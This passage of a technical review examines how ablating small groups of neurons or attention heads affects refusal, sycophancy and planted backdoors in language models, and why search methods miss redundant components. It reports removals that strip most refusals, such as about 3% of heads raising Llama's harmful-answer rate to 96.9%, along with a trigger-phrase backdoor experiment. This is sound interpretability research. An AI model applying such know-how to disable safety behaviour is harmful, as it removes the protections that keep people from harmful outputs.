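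In two more Qwen models, the average effect of a single neuron was only 0.028 and 0.069, while the average violations ranged from 0.74 to 1.48. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations to noise. That is plausible, but redundancy would also produce small single effects and large violations. In the model with the 0.069 average, 50 such effects would add up to about 3.5. Removing 50 neurons lowered the gap by 57%, or about 9 if the original gap was the 16 they mention when discussing this model. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that the joint effect was well above the sum of the single effects.

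Two other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with additivity. On 200 held-out harmful prompts, removing the ten top-ranked neurons of Qwen3-4B lowered the gap by 1.8%, and removing the top twenty lowered it by 39.7%. If the effects added up and higher-ranked neurons had larger effects, removing the first ten should have produced at least half of the larger drop. Perhaps the second ten matter more on these prompts, or perhaps they compensate when the first ten are missing. Removing the second ten alone would help distinguish these explanations.

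Liu and colleagues also copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones. The model then refused all six, and the copied values accounted for 89.5% of the gap. Removing the same neurons from harmful prompts removed only 64% of the gap, so the rest of the model supplied the remaining 36%. The 89.5% and 36% add up to about 125%, as we would expect if the 50 neurons and the rest of the model could partly replace each other. The neurons' effects could therefore be nearly additive within the group even if other parts of the model can partly replace them. This comparison is also approximate because the two experiments used different replacement values.

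Researchers could avoid the filter by testing every combination of a short list. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* did this for ten heads in GPT-2, with five random samples of prompts. All 1,024 combinations took about 21 minutes on an ordinary processor. Fifteen neurons would have 32,768 combinations, still far fewer than a search of a whole model requires. However, each run of a larger model takes more computation.

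### Larger groups and other scales

The effects of removing some larger sets of neurons were far from additive when measured by the number of prompts the model answered. Liu and colleagues chose a separate set of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a refusal and tested the sets on 16 prompts.

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.1-8B complied | Qwen complied |
|---|---|---|
| Each set alone | 14, 0, 0 and 0 | 6, 1, 1 and 0 |
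| All four sets | 1 | 15 |

The paper calls the sets independent because any two shared at most five of their 50 neurons. But even sets with no neurons in common can interact. Ablating the sets together had a much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects in Llama, and a much larger one in Qwen. In Llama, the additional neurons may have had opposite effects, or the text may have deteriorated until it no longer counted as compliance. A threshold could explain the larger effect in Qwen if ablating each set alone brought many prompts close to compliance without changing the answer.

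A pair of neurons for another behaviour shows the same pattern. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing one neuron alone changed the model's verdict on one prompt containing a false claim, removing the other alone changed it on two, and removing both changed it on five. Liu and colleagues describe the neurons as cooperative. When they removed further neurons in order, the third and fourth removals had no visible effect, but after the fifth the model stopped correcting another five false claims. These jumps could occur even if each removal lowers a score steadily, provided the verdicts on several prompts change at about the same point.

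A continuous score can also be misleading. *Gotta Catch them all* removed pairs of attention heads that contribute to sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B and measured the KL divergence, which is how far the next-token probabilities move overall. For three pairs, the joint effect was 1.4–1.7 times the sum of the separate effects, which the paper takes as evidence of cooperation. For three others, it was 0.16–0.28 times the sum, which the paper interprets as redundancy.

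These ratios can arise without any interaction between heads. When changes are small, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads change the logits by the same amount and their effects add exactly, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2 when the changes are in the same direction, 0 when they are in opposite directions, and 1 when they are unrelated. All six pairs lie between 0 and 2. The same reasoning applies to the top ten heads, whose joint effect was 0.96–1.48 times the sum of their individual effects, depending on the type of sycophancy. Testing the logits directly would show whether the heads interact.

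### What remains when the stock refusals are gone

The choice of score matters even more when we ask whether removing the neurons made a model unsafe. All the results below are for the same 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B.

| Measure | Test prompts | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap | 16 used to choose the neurons | 64% smaller |
| Refusal gap | 200 held-out | 57% smaller |
| Form of the response | 520 | 80% changed |
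| Compliance in the small test | 14 that the model had refused | 12 complied (86%) |
| Harmful answers in the large test | 520 | 3 (0.6%) |

The last two rows probably differ so much because the small test used a looser definition of compliance. Its 86% is close to the 80% of responses that changed form in the large test. The small test also cut answers off after 60 tokens, which could have hidden later objections. Its small sample cannot explain the difference, because if the true rate of compliance were 0.6%, the probability of seeing 12 cases in 14 would be practically zero.

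In the large test, 296 of the 520 responses became warnings. Liu and colleagues infer that safe behaviour has several sources. The stock refusals depend on a few dozen neurons. The warnings persisted after the removal of 500 neurons, and none of the tests eliminated the model's factual objections to harmful premises. They attribute both to knowledge from pretraining, which reaches the answer through attention and the residual stream.

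This is redundancy in the sense that the model withholds harmful content until all the sources fail. But the warnings were already active before the neurons were removed. In the paper's printed examples, the intact model often gave the same warning straight after its stock refusal, so removing the neurons mainly deleted the first sentence. The claim that the objections are indestructible also seems to conflict with the small test, where all 14 prompts counted as compliance after 1,000 neurons were removed. The looser definition of compliance would reconcile the two.

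The count of three harmful answers may be too low, because another 96 responses (18%) were hard to classify. Some began as an article or a story on the harmful theme before changing course, and Liu and colleagues consider this category more worrying than the warnings. If all 96 were harmful, the rate would be 19% instead of 0.6%.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found the same gap between the fall in refusals and the rise in harmful answers when small groups of neurons were removed from eight models. Refusals of 100 harmful prompts fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. A judge's rating of how much harmful help the answers gave rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models.

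Whether removing neurons changes a model's decision to refuse or only its wording also depends on the prompts. When Li and colleagues removed 123 neurons from Gemma-4-31B, the drop in refusals measured by a judge was 0.09 times the drop measured by phrase matching on one set of prompts, and 0.97 times on another. The same removal therefore seems to have changed the model's phrasing on the first set and its decision on the second.

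### When removal leaves a model no less safe

Removing more components does not always produce more harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues removed five successively larger groups of safety heads from the chat model Vicuna-7B. The harmful-answer rate was 24, 29, 41, 35 and 36 percentage points above its starting value on one set of prompts, and 13, 15, 9, 9 and 9 points above it on another. A damaged model may also become evasive, besides producing nonsense. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), a Qwen model gave no evasive replies with 50 heads removed, but 36% of its replies were evasive with 150 removed and 46% with 200. In many of these, the model began by saying it was not sure what the user meant.

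In one case, removing safety neurons made refusals firmer. After Liu and colleagues removed the 50 general safety neurons, 7 of 17 responses to suicide-related prompts changed from unclear to a refusal. To find out why, they repeated the search using only suicide-related prompts. The new set shared 66% of its neurons with the general one, but the most important general neuron did not rank in the top 500 in the new search. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removal eliminated neurons that soften the wording of refusals but left others that matter for this topic.

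In the printed examples, the intact model wrote that it was "unable to" provide the information, and the ablated model wrote that it "cannot". Both withheld it, so the improvement may come mostly from how the researchers classified the wording. On another suicide-related prompt, the same removal turned a refusal into the opening of a short story. The seven cases show that removing safety neurons can strengthen some refusals, but not that it makes the model safer on this topic overall.

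Components that oppose refusal provide stronger evidence. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before answering, and found attention heads that suppress refusal near the end of those steps. Removing a small share of these heads reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%.

### Differences between model families

The same procedure had very different effects in different models. The table shows how much the refusal gap fell after Liu and colleagues removed 50 neurons, and the ratio they use to predict that fall. The ratio is what the last layer adds to the refusal signal, divided by the amount already in the stream entering that layer.

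| Model | Fall in refusal gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | not given |

Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of removal. The ratio is less reliable for individual models, since Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B had equal drops despite very different ratios. The drops also vary between tests. For 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the paper reports drops of 34%, 39% and 47% in different places. A method that chose neurons by gradients produced a 49% drop in that model, so part of the difference between model families may come from a selection rule that works better on Qwen.

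Liu and colleagues found no effect in Gemma-2-9B, however many safety neurons they removed, and none in a Gemma-4 model. They note that Gemma-2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and suggest that attention cancels the neurons' safety signal before it reaches the answer. The extra normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because it applies to every behaviour, and removing 200 sycophancy neurons from Gemma-2-9B still lowered the corresponding gap for sycophancy by 58%.

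A zero effect could also mean that the search chose the wrong neurons. Liu and colleagues say their usual formula for c gives false positives in models with this extra normalisation, and they derive a correction. Alternatively, the model may have had backups for every neuron they removed. In Gemma-4-31B, switching off the 123 neurons that Li and colleagues found lowered the judged refusal rate for direct harmful requests by about 27 percentage points, from 98%. Their search found 59 of those neurons only after they had switched off those found in earlier rounds.

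## How do search methods choose a group, and which interactions do they miss?

Some search methods score every component once and take the highest scorers, some rescore the remaining components after each removal, and some adjust a switch for every component at the same time. Any of these methods can miss components that back each other up if it starts from an intact model, because removing one of those components has no effect until the others are gone.

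A toy model with four components, A, B, C and D, shows how this happens. Each component has a switch (a, b, c or d) that is 1 when the component works normally and 0 when an experimenter has ablated it. Values in between stand for partial ablation. The refusal gap is

g = −3 + 4 × min(1, a + b) + 1.5c + d,

and the model refuses if g is above zero. The term min(1, a + b) equals a + b or 1, whichever is smaller, so A and B can each supply 4 points but never more than 4 together. C and D contribute independently.

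| Removed | Refusal gap | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | – |
| A | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | 3.5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 2.5 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 4 |

As long as either A or B works, the gap is at least 1 and the model refuses. The only minimal breaking set is therefore {A, B}.

### Ranking each component once

The simplest method removes each component on its own from the intact model, records the drop in the gap, and takes the k components with the largest drops. In the toy model, the scores are 0 for A, 0 for B, 1.5 for C and 1 for D. For k = 2, the method picks {C, D}, and removing them leaves the gap at 1. For k = 3, it adds either A or B arbitrarily, because their scores are tied, and the gap stays at 1. It reaches a breaking set only at k = 4, when it removes every component.

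Using more prompts would not correct this, because the scores are accurate and removing A alone has no effect. A longer list helps in the toy model only because that model has just four components. In a real model, A and B would be among hundreds of heads or hundreds of thousands of neurons with scores near zero.

### Greedy search

A greedy search removes the component with the largest effect, rescores the rest in the damaged model, and repeats. The table gives the scores in each round for the toy model.

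| Round | A | B | C | D | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | C |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | D |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | – | A, by an arbitrary choice |
| 4 | – | 4 | – | – | B |

Rescoring doesn't help until one member of the pair has been removed, and the scores in the first two rounds provide no reason to remove either. An experimenter who stops when the scores reach zero will stop after round 2 and conclude that C and D are the only components that matter.

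The result changes if A also adds 2 points to the gap directly, so that the intact gap is 5.5 and removing A alone lowers it by 2. The greedy search now removes A first. In the next round B's score rises from 0 to 4, so the search removes B as well, and the gap falls to −0.5. A one-time ranking would have chosen A and C, leaving a gap of 2. Greedy search can thus find a backup, but only after it has removed, for some other reason, the component being backed up.

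Greedy search can also select unnecessary components, such as C and D in the original toy model. Switching the removed components back on one at a time shows which ones are unnecessary. With all four removed, the gap is −3. Restoring C raises it to −1.5, and restoring D as well raises it to −0.5, so the model still complies and neither belongs in a minimal breaking set. This second pass can trim a set that is too large, but it can't add a backup that the first pass missed.

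The search could instead test pairs in each round. It would then find A and B at once, but testing pairs takes too much compute to be practical for a real model, and the search would still miss a group of three backups. Factorization machines avoid this computation by looking for pairs among activations rather than ablations. Exact searches avoid it by testing every subset of a short list. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this with 12 neurons.

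### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search is reliable when returns diminish, meaning that removing a component has less effect (or the same effect) when more of the others are already gone. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. With v(S) for the drop in the gap when an experimenter removes the set S, it requires that

v(S with x) − v(S) ≥ v(T with x) − v(T)

for every component x outside T, whenever T contains all of S. In terms of interactions, no pair may have a positive interaction, whatever else is missing. Chains satisfy this condition and so do independent components.

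George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedily chosen group of k components achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the effect of the best group of that size, if returns diminish and removing more components never raises the gap. This minimum is 75% for two components, 67% for five, and never less than about 63%.

To prove this, suppose the best group of k components has an effect of V and the greedy search has reached an effect of v. Removing the whole best group as well would bring the effect to at least V, so its members would together add at least V − v. Because returns diminish, each member adds at least as much when removed next as it would after the others. At least one of them must therefore add at least (V − v)/k if removed next. The greedy search removes whichever component adds the most, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to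 V. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of V.

When components are redundant, the proof can no longer infer from a group's large effect that one of its members has a large effect alone. In the toy model, the best pair, A and B, has an effect of 4, so the proof would require A or B to have an effect of at least 2 alone, but neither has any. The greedy pair, C and D, has an effect of 2.5, which is 62.5% of the best pair's effect and below the 75% that the theorem guarantees. If C and D contributed only 0.01 each, the greedy pair would achieve 0.5%. There is therefore no general lower limit on the share of the best effect that greedy search achieves when components can back each other up.

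If the search starts with every component off and switches them on, the sign of every pair's interaction reverses, so returns diminish for backups but grow for chains. Real models contain both, so the guarantee does not hold whether the search switches components off or on.

### Learned masks

A learned mask treats the search as an optimisation problem. Every component gets a switch that can take any value from 0 to 1, and gradient descent changes all the switches together in many small steps. To find a breaking set in the toy model, we could minimise

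g + 0.5 × (number of components switched off),

where a half-closed switch counts as half a component. The second term is a price that stops the search from removing components that barely matter. At each step, a switch moves down if lowering it reduces the gap by more than 0.5 per unit, and up otherwise.

Starting from the intact model, the gap changes by 1.5 per unit of C's switch and by 1 per unit of D's, so both move down to 0. A's slope is zero because a + b starts at 2, and lowering a to 0.9 gives 1.9, which is still above 1. The same is true of B, so the removal penalty keeps A's and B's switches at 1. The search ends with {C, D} and an objective of 2, although removing all four components would give −1. Adjusting the switches together doesn't help if neither slope shows that moving both would lower the objective.

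The slope is zero for the same reason that removing A has no effect. When two active components each supply enough on their own, the response of the part of the model that reads them has levelled off, so slightly changing one component or removing it entirely leaves the response the same. In a real network the curve is rarely perfectly flat, so the slopes are small rather than zero. A silent backup has a zero slope for a different reason. Its switch multiplies an output that is already zero, so moving the switch changes nothing until the main component has weakened.

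The starting values of the switches determine whether the search finds A and B.

| Starting values of a and b | Slope of the gap for each | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | Both on |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | Both on |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 4 | Both off |
| 0 and 0 | 4 | Both off |

The search can detect the pair when a + b is below 1. If both starting values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, this happens half the time, so the chance that five restarts all miss the pair is 1 in 32. Restarts help less when more components are redundant. With three components that can each supply the 4 points, a random start works one time in six, and with five components, one time in 120.

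Random noise during the search has a similar effect. Suppose the noise switches each component off with probability p at each step. Lowering A's switch reduces the gap only when B is off, so the average slope is 4p. At 5% noise the slope is 0.2, which is less than the penalty of 0.5, and the search switches A back on. At 20% noise it is 0.8, and the search removes A. The noise therefore has to be strong enough that both members are off together reasonably often, but a real model with a fifth of its components off may no longer produce sensible text.

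Another method averages each slope along a path from the intact model to the fully ablated one, with all the switches lowered at the same rate. A's slope is 0 for the first half of this path and 4 for the second half, so its average is 2, and so is B's. The averages for C and D are 1.5 and 1. Ranking by these averages puts A and B first, but half the path runs through models that are more than half ablated.

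The starting point matters for all three strategies. Chen and colleagues compared them on the AND gates (chains), OR gates (backups) and ADDER gates described earlier. ADDER gates caused no difficulty from either starting point.

| Method | Backups, from the intact model | Chains, from the intact model | Backups, from the ablated model | Chains, from the ablated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
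| Greedy search | Partly found | Found | Found | Partly found |
| Learned mask | Partly found | Found | Found | Partly found |

Here, "ablated" components take their values from a corrupted prompt. The greedy searches and masks in this comparison look for sufficient sets rather than breaking sets, so they find part of a backup group where the searches above found none.

### General methods: ACDC and edge pruning

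Most automatic searches look for a small set of components or connections that reproduces a behaviour while everything else is off. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a greedy method called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, testing each connection by replacing its value with the one it takes on a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC cuts the connection permanently and tests the next one with all earlier cuts still in place.

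If this procedure tests the toy model's components in alphabetical order with a threshold of 0.5, it removes A, which loses no points. It then keeps B, because removing it would now lose 4 points, and keeps C and D, leaving {B, C, D}. Testing B before A gives {A, C, D} instead. Either set is enough for the toy model to refuse, but removing either set from the intact model leaves a gap of 1, so neither is a breaking set.

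Conmy and colleagues found the same weakness when they built an OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads. ACDC recovered one of the two heads. A learned mask also recovered one head, along with several irrelevant parts, and a gradient ranking recovered neither.

Search methods miss some interactions partly because of what they look for. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest set that reproduces a behaviour contains every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal ends the behaviour contains every input to an OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. A method that favours small sets that reproduce the behaviour will therefore discard the backup inputs to OR gates, even if it works perfectly.

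ACDC nevertheless performed well on some tasks. When GPT-2 small had to produce a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand. It did worse with components that oppose a behaviour. On the name task, it found the heads that lower the right name's logit only at a very low threshold. At that threshold it kept 443 connections, including some to heads that the original study had not described. When Conmy and colleagues scored the search by the difference between the two names' logits, it never found the opposing heads, because cutting them improves the score.

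Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replaced the greedy search with a learned mask that has a switch for each connection. They criticise ACDC for failing to capture how connections interact, and gradient rankings for ignoring whether other connections are present. A partly open switch passes on a mixture of its connection's normal and corrupted values. Each training step draws random noise for every switch, in a way that often sets switches to exactly 0 or 1. The target share of connections to remove rises gradually during training.

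The methods were compared on 200 sentences from a more varied version of the name task. Each method kept 3.4% of the connections in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Distance from the full model's predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

The distance is the KL divergence, and choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69. The gap between the methods was smaller on simpler tasks. The comparison suggests that accounting for several connections at once can matter a lot, although the gradient ranking also makes errors in estimating single effects.

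Edge pruning can still leave out backups, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe a check that can reveal this. They removed each connection once from the full model and once from the circuit they had found. Connections that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, but some that had no effect in the full model had a small effect in the circuit. They suggest that the circuit may lack backup components that the full model still has. In the toy model, the circuit {B, C, D} loses 4 points when B is removed, while the full model loses none. This difference suggests that the circuit is missing A.

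Restarting a search can also find alternative circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 random starts on each of three tasks. The circuits for a given task reproduced the model's predictions about equally well, but two of them typically had an overlap (IoU) of only 0.5–0.7. The connections that differ may be redundant or may contribute too little to affect which ones the search selects.

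### A greedy search for safety heads

Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search to look for groups of attention heads that support refusal. Their basic score for a head h on a harmful prompt q is

D(p(q) ‖ p₋ₕ(q)),

the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the head intact and with it ablated. The score doesn't measure refusal directly. Zhou and colleagues argue that a chat model's refusals are so uniform that any departure from them probably means a shift towards answering, but a head whose loss merely garbles the output would score highly as well. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, later described the score as the fall in the probability of a refusal, which is a narrower quantity than the original formula measures.

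Zhou and colleagues removed the highest-scoring head, which they chose separately for each prompt. In Llama-2-7B-chat, this raised the harmful-answer rate from 0.04 to 0.64, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, and the removed head held less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna-7B, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Because the head could differ between prompts, these figures do not describe the removal of one fixed head.

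For a whole dataset, they used a different score. They recorded the residual stream after the last layer for every harmful prompt, stacked these vectors into a matrix, and found its main directions with singular value decomposition. They then repeated this with a head ablated. The head's score is the sum of the angles between the old and new directions, so a score of zero means that ablating the head left them unchanged.

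The greedy search starts with an empty group. In each round, it ablates the current group together with each remaining head in turn, then adds the head that gives the highest dataset score. Choosing five heads from 1,024 this way takes about 5,100 tests, while testing every possible group of five would take 9.3 trillion. The table gives the resulting rise in Llama-2-7B-chat's harmful-answer rate, in percentage points.

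| Heads removed | MaliciousInstruct prompts | JailbreakBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 58 |
| 2 | 68 | 65 |
| 3 | 72 | 68 |
| 4 | 70 | 62 |
| 5 | 66 | 63 |

A single head accounts for most of the effect, and grouping adds at most 9 or 10 points. We cannot tell from these figures whether the heads interact, because the table does not include the effect of removing the second or third head alone.

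The result shows that refusal in this model was not fully redundant, because when removing one head turned a refusal into an answer, no other component made up for the loss. The search could still have missed a backup pair like the one in the toy model. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that joint effects would mostly involve other attention heads, so their search could not find a neuron that backs up a head.

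The harmful-answer rate comes from checking answers against a list of about 40 refusal phrases. The list includes "However" and "illegal", so a harmful answer with a disclaimer could count as a refusal. The type of ablation mattered even more. With the paper's other ablation method, removing one to five heads from Llama-2-7B-chat raised the rate by no more than 3 points on either dataset.

Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B are both fine-tuned from the same base model, Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring heads in each and found considerable overlap with both ablation methods. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. They conclude that pretraining shapes much of what these heads do. In support of this, they found that Llama-2-7B-chat remained almost as safe when given the attention weights of the base model, which had no safety training. The chat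 model may therefore use information that the heads already extracted before safety training.

### A learned mask for a planted backdoor

Yu and colleagues apply learned masks to safety behaviour. Their general objective is

D(full model ‖ masked model) + λ × (sum of all switches),

where D is again the KL divergence and λ sets the price of keeping a component. Minimising it gives a small set of components that reproduces the full model's behaviour.

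The toy model shows why partly open switches are a problem. If the search starts with A and B both on, the penalty lowers both switches until a + b = 1, for example at 0.5 each. The gap is still intact, but each component is only half on. Rounding both switches down would lose 4 points, and rounding both up would keep a component that the model doesn't need. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues round every switch to 0 or 1 whenever they run the model during training, but compute the gradient as if they had not rounded it. This method, called the straight-through estimator, ensures that the search only evaluates models that an experimenter could build.

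Their main test was a planted backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which trained it to give a fixed refusal whenever a request began with a nonsense phrase. They then trained two masks together on 100 examples, one to leave a model that answered normally with or without the phrase, and the other to isolate a circuit that produced the refusal. The objective also penalised overlap between the two and rewarded a large clean model and a small backdoor circuit.

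The clean model lacked only 0.42% of the neurons, counting individual outputs of the attention matrices as neurons. Requests from a different dataset triggered the planted refusal 0.4% of the time, down from 100%. Accuracy on a school mathematics test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%, and the answers to requests with the phrase again resembled the original model's.

Other backdoors were harder to remove. In one, a poetic style triggered the planted response, a wrong news category. In Llama, the rate of this response fell from 100% to 15% on familiar data and to 30% on a different dataset. The corresponding rates in Qwen3-8B were 11% and 7%.

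A low response rate alone does not prove that a search has found the backdoor. Without the straight-through estimator, the rate for the refusal backdoor in Llama also fell to 0%, but the model's score on the mathematics test fell to 0% too, because the search had destroyed the model's ability to answer anything.

Yu and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary safety training in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing about 3% of the heads and 0.8% of the neurons raised the harmful-answer rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. *CircuitBreak* (2026), a paper about defeating safeguards, reports that considering joint effects gives much smaller groups, but its baselines did not all measure group size against the same total.

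We can't tell from either mask in *SafeSeek* how the components it selects interact, because Yu and colleagues did not remove them individually, but the sizes they report for the refusal backdoor offer a clue. In Llama, 1.7% of the neurons were enough to produce the planted refusal with everything else off. The paper treats this sufficient set and the 0.42% removed from the clean model as the same circuit. It also reports that the sufficient set and the clean model shared 1.70% of the neurons, and takes this small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities.

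But 1.70% is almost the whole sufficient set. If the percentages refer to the same neurons, the clean model still contained nearly all of the circuit that could produce the backdoor, and the neurons whose removal stopped the backdoor were mostly outside that circuit.

Opposing components could explain this. Suppose a backdoor works when its score is above zero, components P and H each add 2 to the score, and component O subtracts 3. The intact model has a score of 1, so the backdoor works. Removing H lowers the score to −1, so the backdoor stops working even with P present. Keeping only P gives a score of 2, so the backdoor works. So {P} is a sufficient set and {H} is a breaking set, yet they share no components.

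## Can one behaviour have several minimal sets?

One behaviour can have several minimal sets, and two of them may share no members, so searches that return different sets can both be correct. In GPT-2 small, researchers have found two circuits that each complete the name task perfectly with everything else switched off, although they share only about 4% of their connections. However, those circuits are far from minimal, and the part they share may produce most of the behaviour.

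### Minimal sets and smallest sets

A set is minimal if nothing can be left out of it without losing its effect, and smallest if no other set with the same effect has fewer members. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set may not be smallest. Suppose a model refuses as long as component A works together with either B or C. Removing A ends refusal, so {A} is a minimal breaking set. Removing both B and C also ends refusal, but removing only one of them does not, so {B, C} is minimal too, though it is twice as large.

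*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a sufficient set can be minimal, meaning that nothing can be left out. Its toy network takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output y. Component P computes y, Q₁ and Q₂ both compute x, R₁ and R₂ both compute whether exactly one of x and y is 1, and Z always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1, so the two Qs cancel, the two Rs cancel, and P's value remains.

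| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one member is known to be essential | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member breaks the set | P, Q₁, Q₂ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of members breaks the set | Q₁, R₁ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient set anywhere has fewer members | P |

The set {P, Q₁, Q₂} passes a minimality check that removes one member at a time, because removing a single Q leaves the other uncancelled. But removing both Qs leaves P, which works alone. So a set can look minimal simply because the experimenter never removed two members together.

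### How sufficient sets determine breaking sets

If removing more components never restores a behaviour that has already stopped, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, then a breaking set must contain at least one member of every sufficient set. If a removal missed some sufficient set entirely, that set would still work and the other remaining components could not stop the behaviour, so it would continue. Conversely, a removal that takes a member from every sufficient set leaves none intact, so the behaviour stops.

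In a hypothetical model, components A and C each detect harmful requests, and B and D each turn a detection into a refusal. B responds only to A, while D responds to either detector. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore AB, AD and CD. Removing any single component does not end refusal, but removing A and C, A and D, or B and D does. Removing any other pair leaves one of the sufficient sets intact, so the model still refuses.

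| Removed | Sufficient sets left | Still refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | CD | Yes |
| A and C | None | No |
| A and D | None | No |
| B and C | AD | Yes |
| B and D | None | No |
| C and D | AB | Yes |

The minimal breaking sets are AC, AD and BD. One search might return AC, the two detectors, and another might return BD, the two components that produce the refusal. These sets share no components, but both searches are correct, and no breaking set in this model is smaller. An experimenter who used overlap to test reliability would wrongly reject at least one of the two results.

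If a behaviour has k sufficient sets with no members in common, an experimenter must remove at least k components to stop it, because each removal can damage only one of those sets. The number of disjoint sufficient sets is therefore a useful measure of redundancy, but it gives only a lower limit. For example, if any two of A, B and C are enough, no two of the sufficient sets AB, AC and BC are disjoint, but removing one component still leaves a working pair.

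### When removing more restores the behaviour

Opposing components violate monotonicity. In the backdoor example from the previous section, removing the supporting component H stops the backdoor, but removing the opposing component O as well starts it again.

Self-repair can have the same effect if a backup responds to the wrong signal. Suppose A detects harm, M turns A's output into a refusal, and B can produce a refusal by itself but is inactive whenever A is active.

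| Removed | What happens | Still refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and M produce the refusal | Yes |
| M | A keeps B silent | No |
| A | B takes over | Yes |
| A and M | B takes over | Yes |

Here {M} is a breaking set and {B} is a sufficient set, and they have no components in common. The backup heads on the name task could behave this way, since they respond partly to a signal that another head has already copied the name. Removing neurons also made some refusals firmer on suicide-related prompts, which is another reason not to assume monotonicity in safety research.

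If a sufficient set and a breaking set have no common member, monotonicity fails, provided that the experimenter used the same prompts, ablation method and pass mark for both. Most studies that look for both kinds of set already have the two lists, so this check needs no further search.

### Why nobody can guarantee finding the smallest set quickly

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how the difficulty of such searches grows with network size. They studied MLPs without attention heads and treated every neuron as a separate component.

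Deciding whether a network has a sufficient set of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. Deciding whether a breaking set of a given size exists is also NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If a sufficient set must work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is even harder.

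Approximate answers are also hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation, including a set that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons, and ruled out an efficient method for each under standard assumptions. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. Counting the sufficient sets is also intractable in general, so an experimenter who has found one cannot efficiently work out how many others exist.

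Adolfi and colleagues distinguish the problem of finding a set that breaks the whole network from that of finding a set that overlaps every sufficient set. The two problems coincide under monotonicity but can differ without it. The second is also NP-hard.

A quasi-minimal set is easier to find and takes very few tests. The experimenter puts the components in some order and removes the first half. If the behaviour survives, the next test removes more components, and if it stops, the next test removes fewer. Each test halves the range, until two sets remain that differ by one component, and only the larger produces the behaviour. For 1,024 heads this takes 10 tests. The larger set is quasi-minimal, with one component known to be essential and possibly hundreds that are superfluous.

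Testing whether a behaviour survives every removal of up to k components from a short list is also feasible, because the amount of computation depends mainly on the length of the list. Adolfi and colleagues left open whether it is hard to find a minimal sufficient set of any size.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network's structure might make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They argue that ACDC, the greedy search that cuts connections one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal sets, which would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and change with its settings.

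### Circuits with a proof of minimality

Under monotonicity, removing more components never makes a failing set work, so a greedy search finds a subset-minimal set in one pass. The search tests each component once and removes it if the remaining set still works. If it keeps A because removing A would break the set, later removals can't make A dispensable. Without monotonicity, the search has to repeat its passes until no single removal succeeds. This can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components, and it guarantees only local minimality, because removing several components together might still leave a working set.

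Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by defining a working circuit more strictly. Ordinary tests fix the rest of the network at one replacement value, such as zero. Their test requires the circuit to match the full network for every input in a continuous region and every combination of values that the other components can take across that region. Restoring a component gives it a value the test already covered, so it cannot break the circuit. The argument holds only if every mixture of activations from different inputs counts as an allowed combination.

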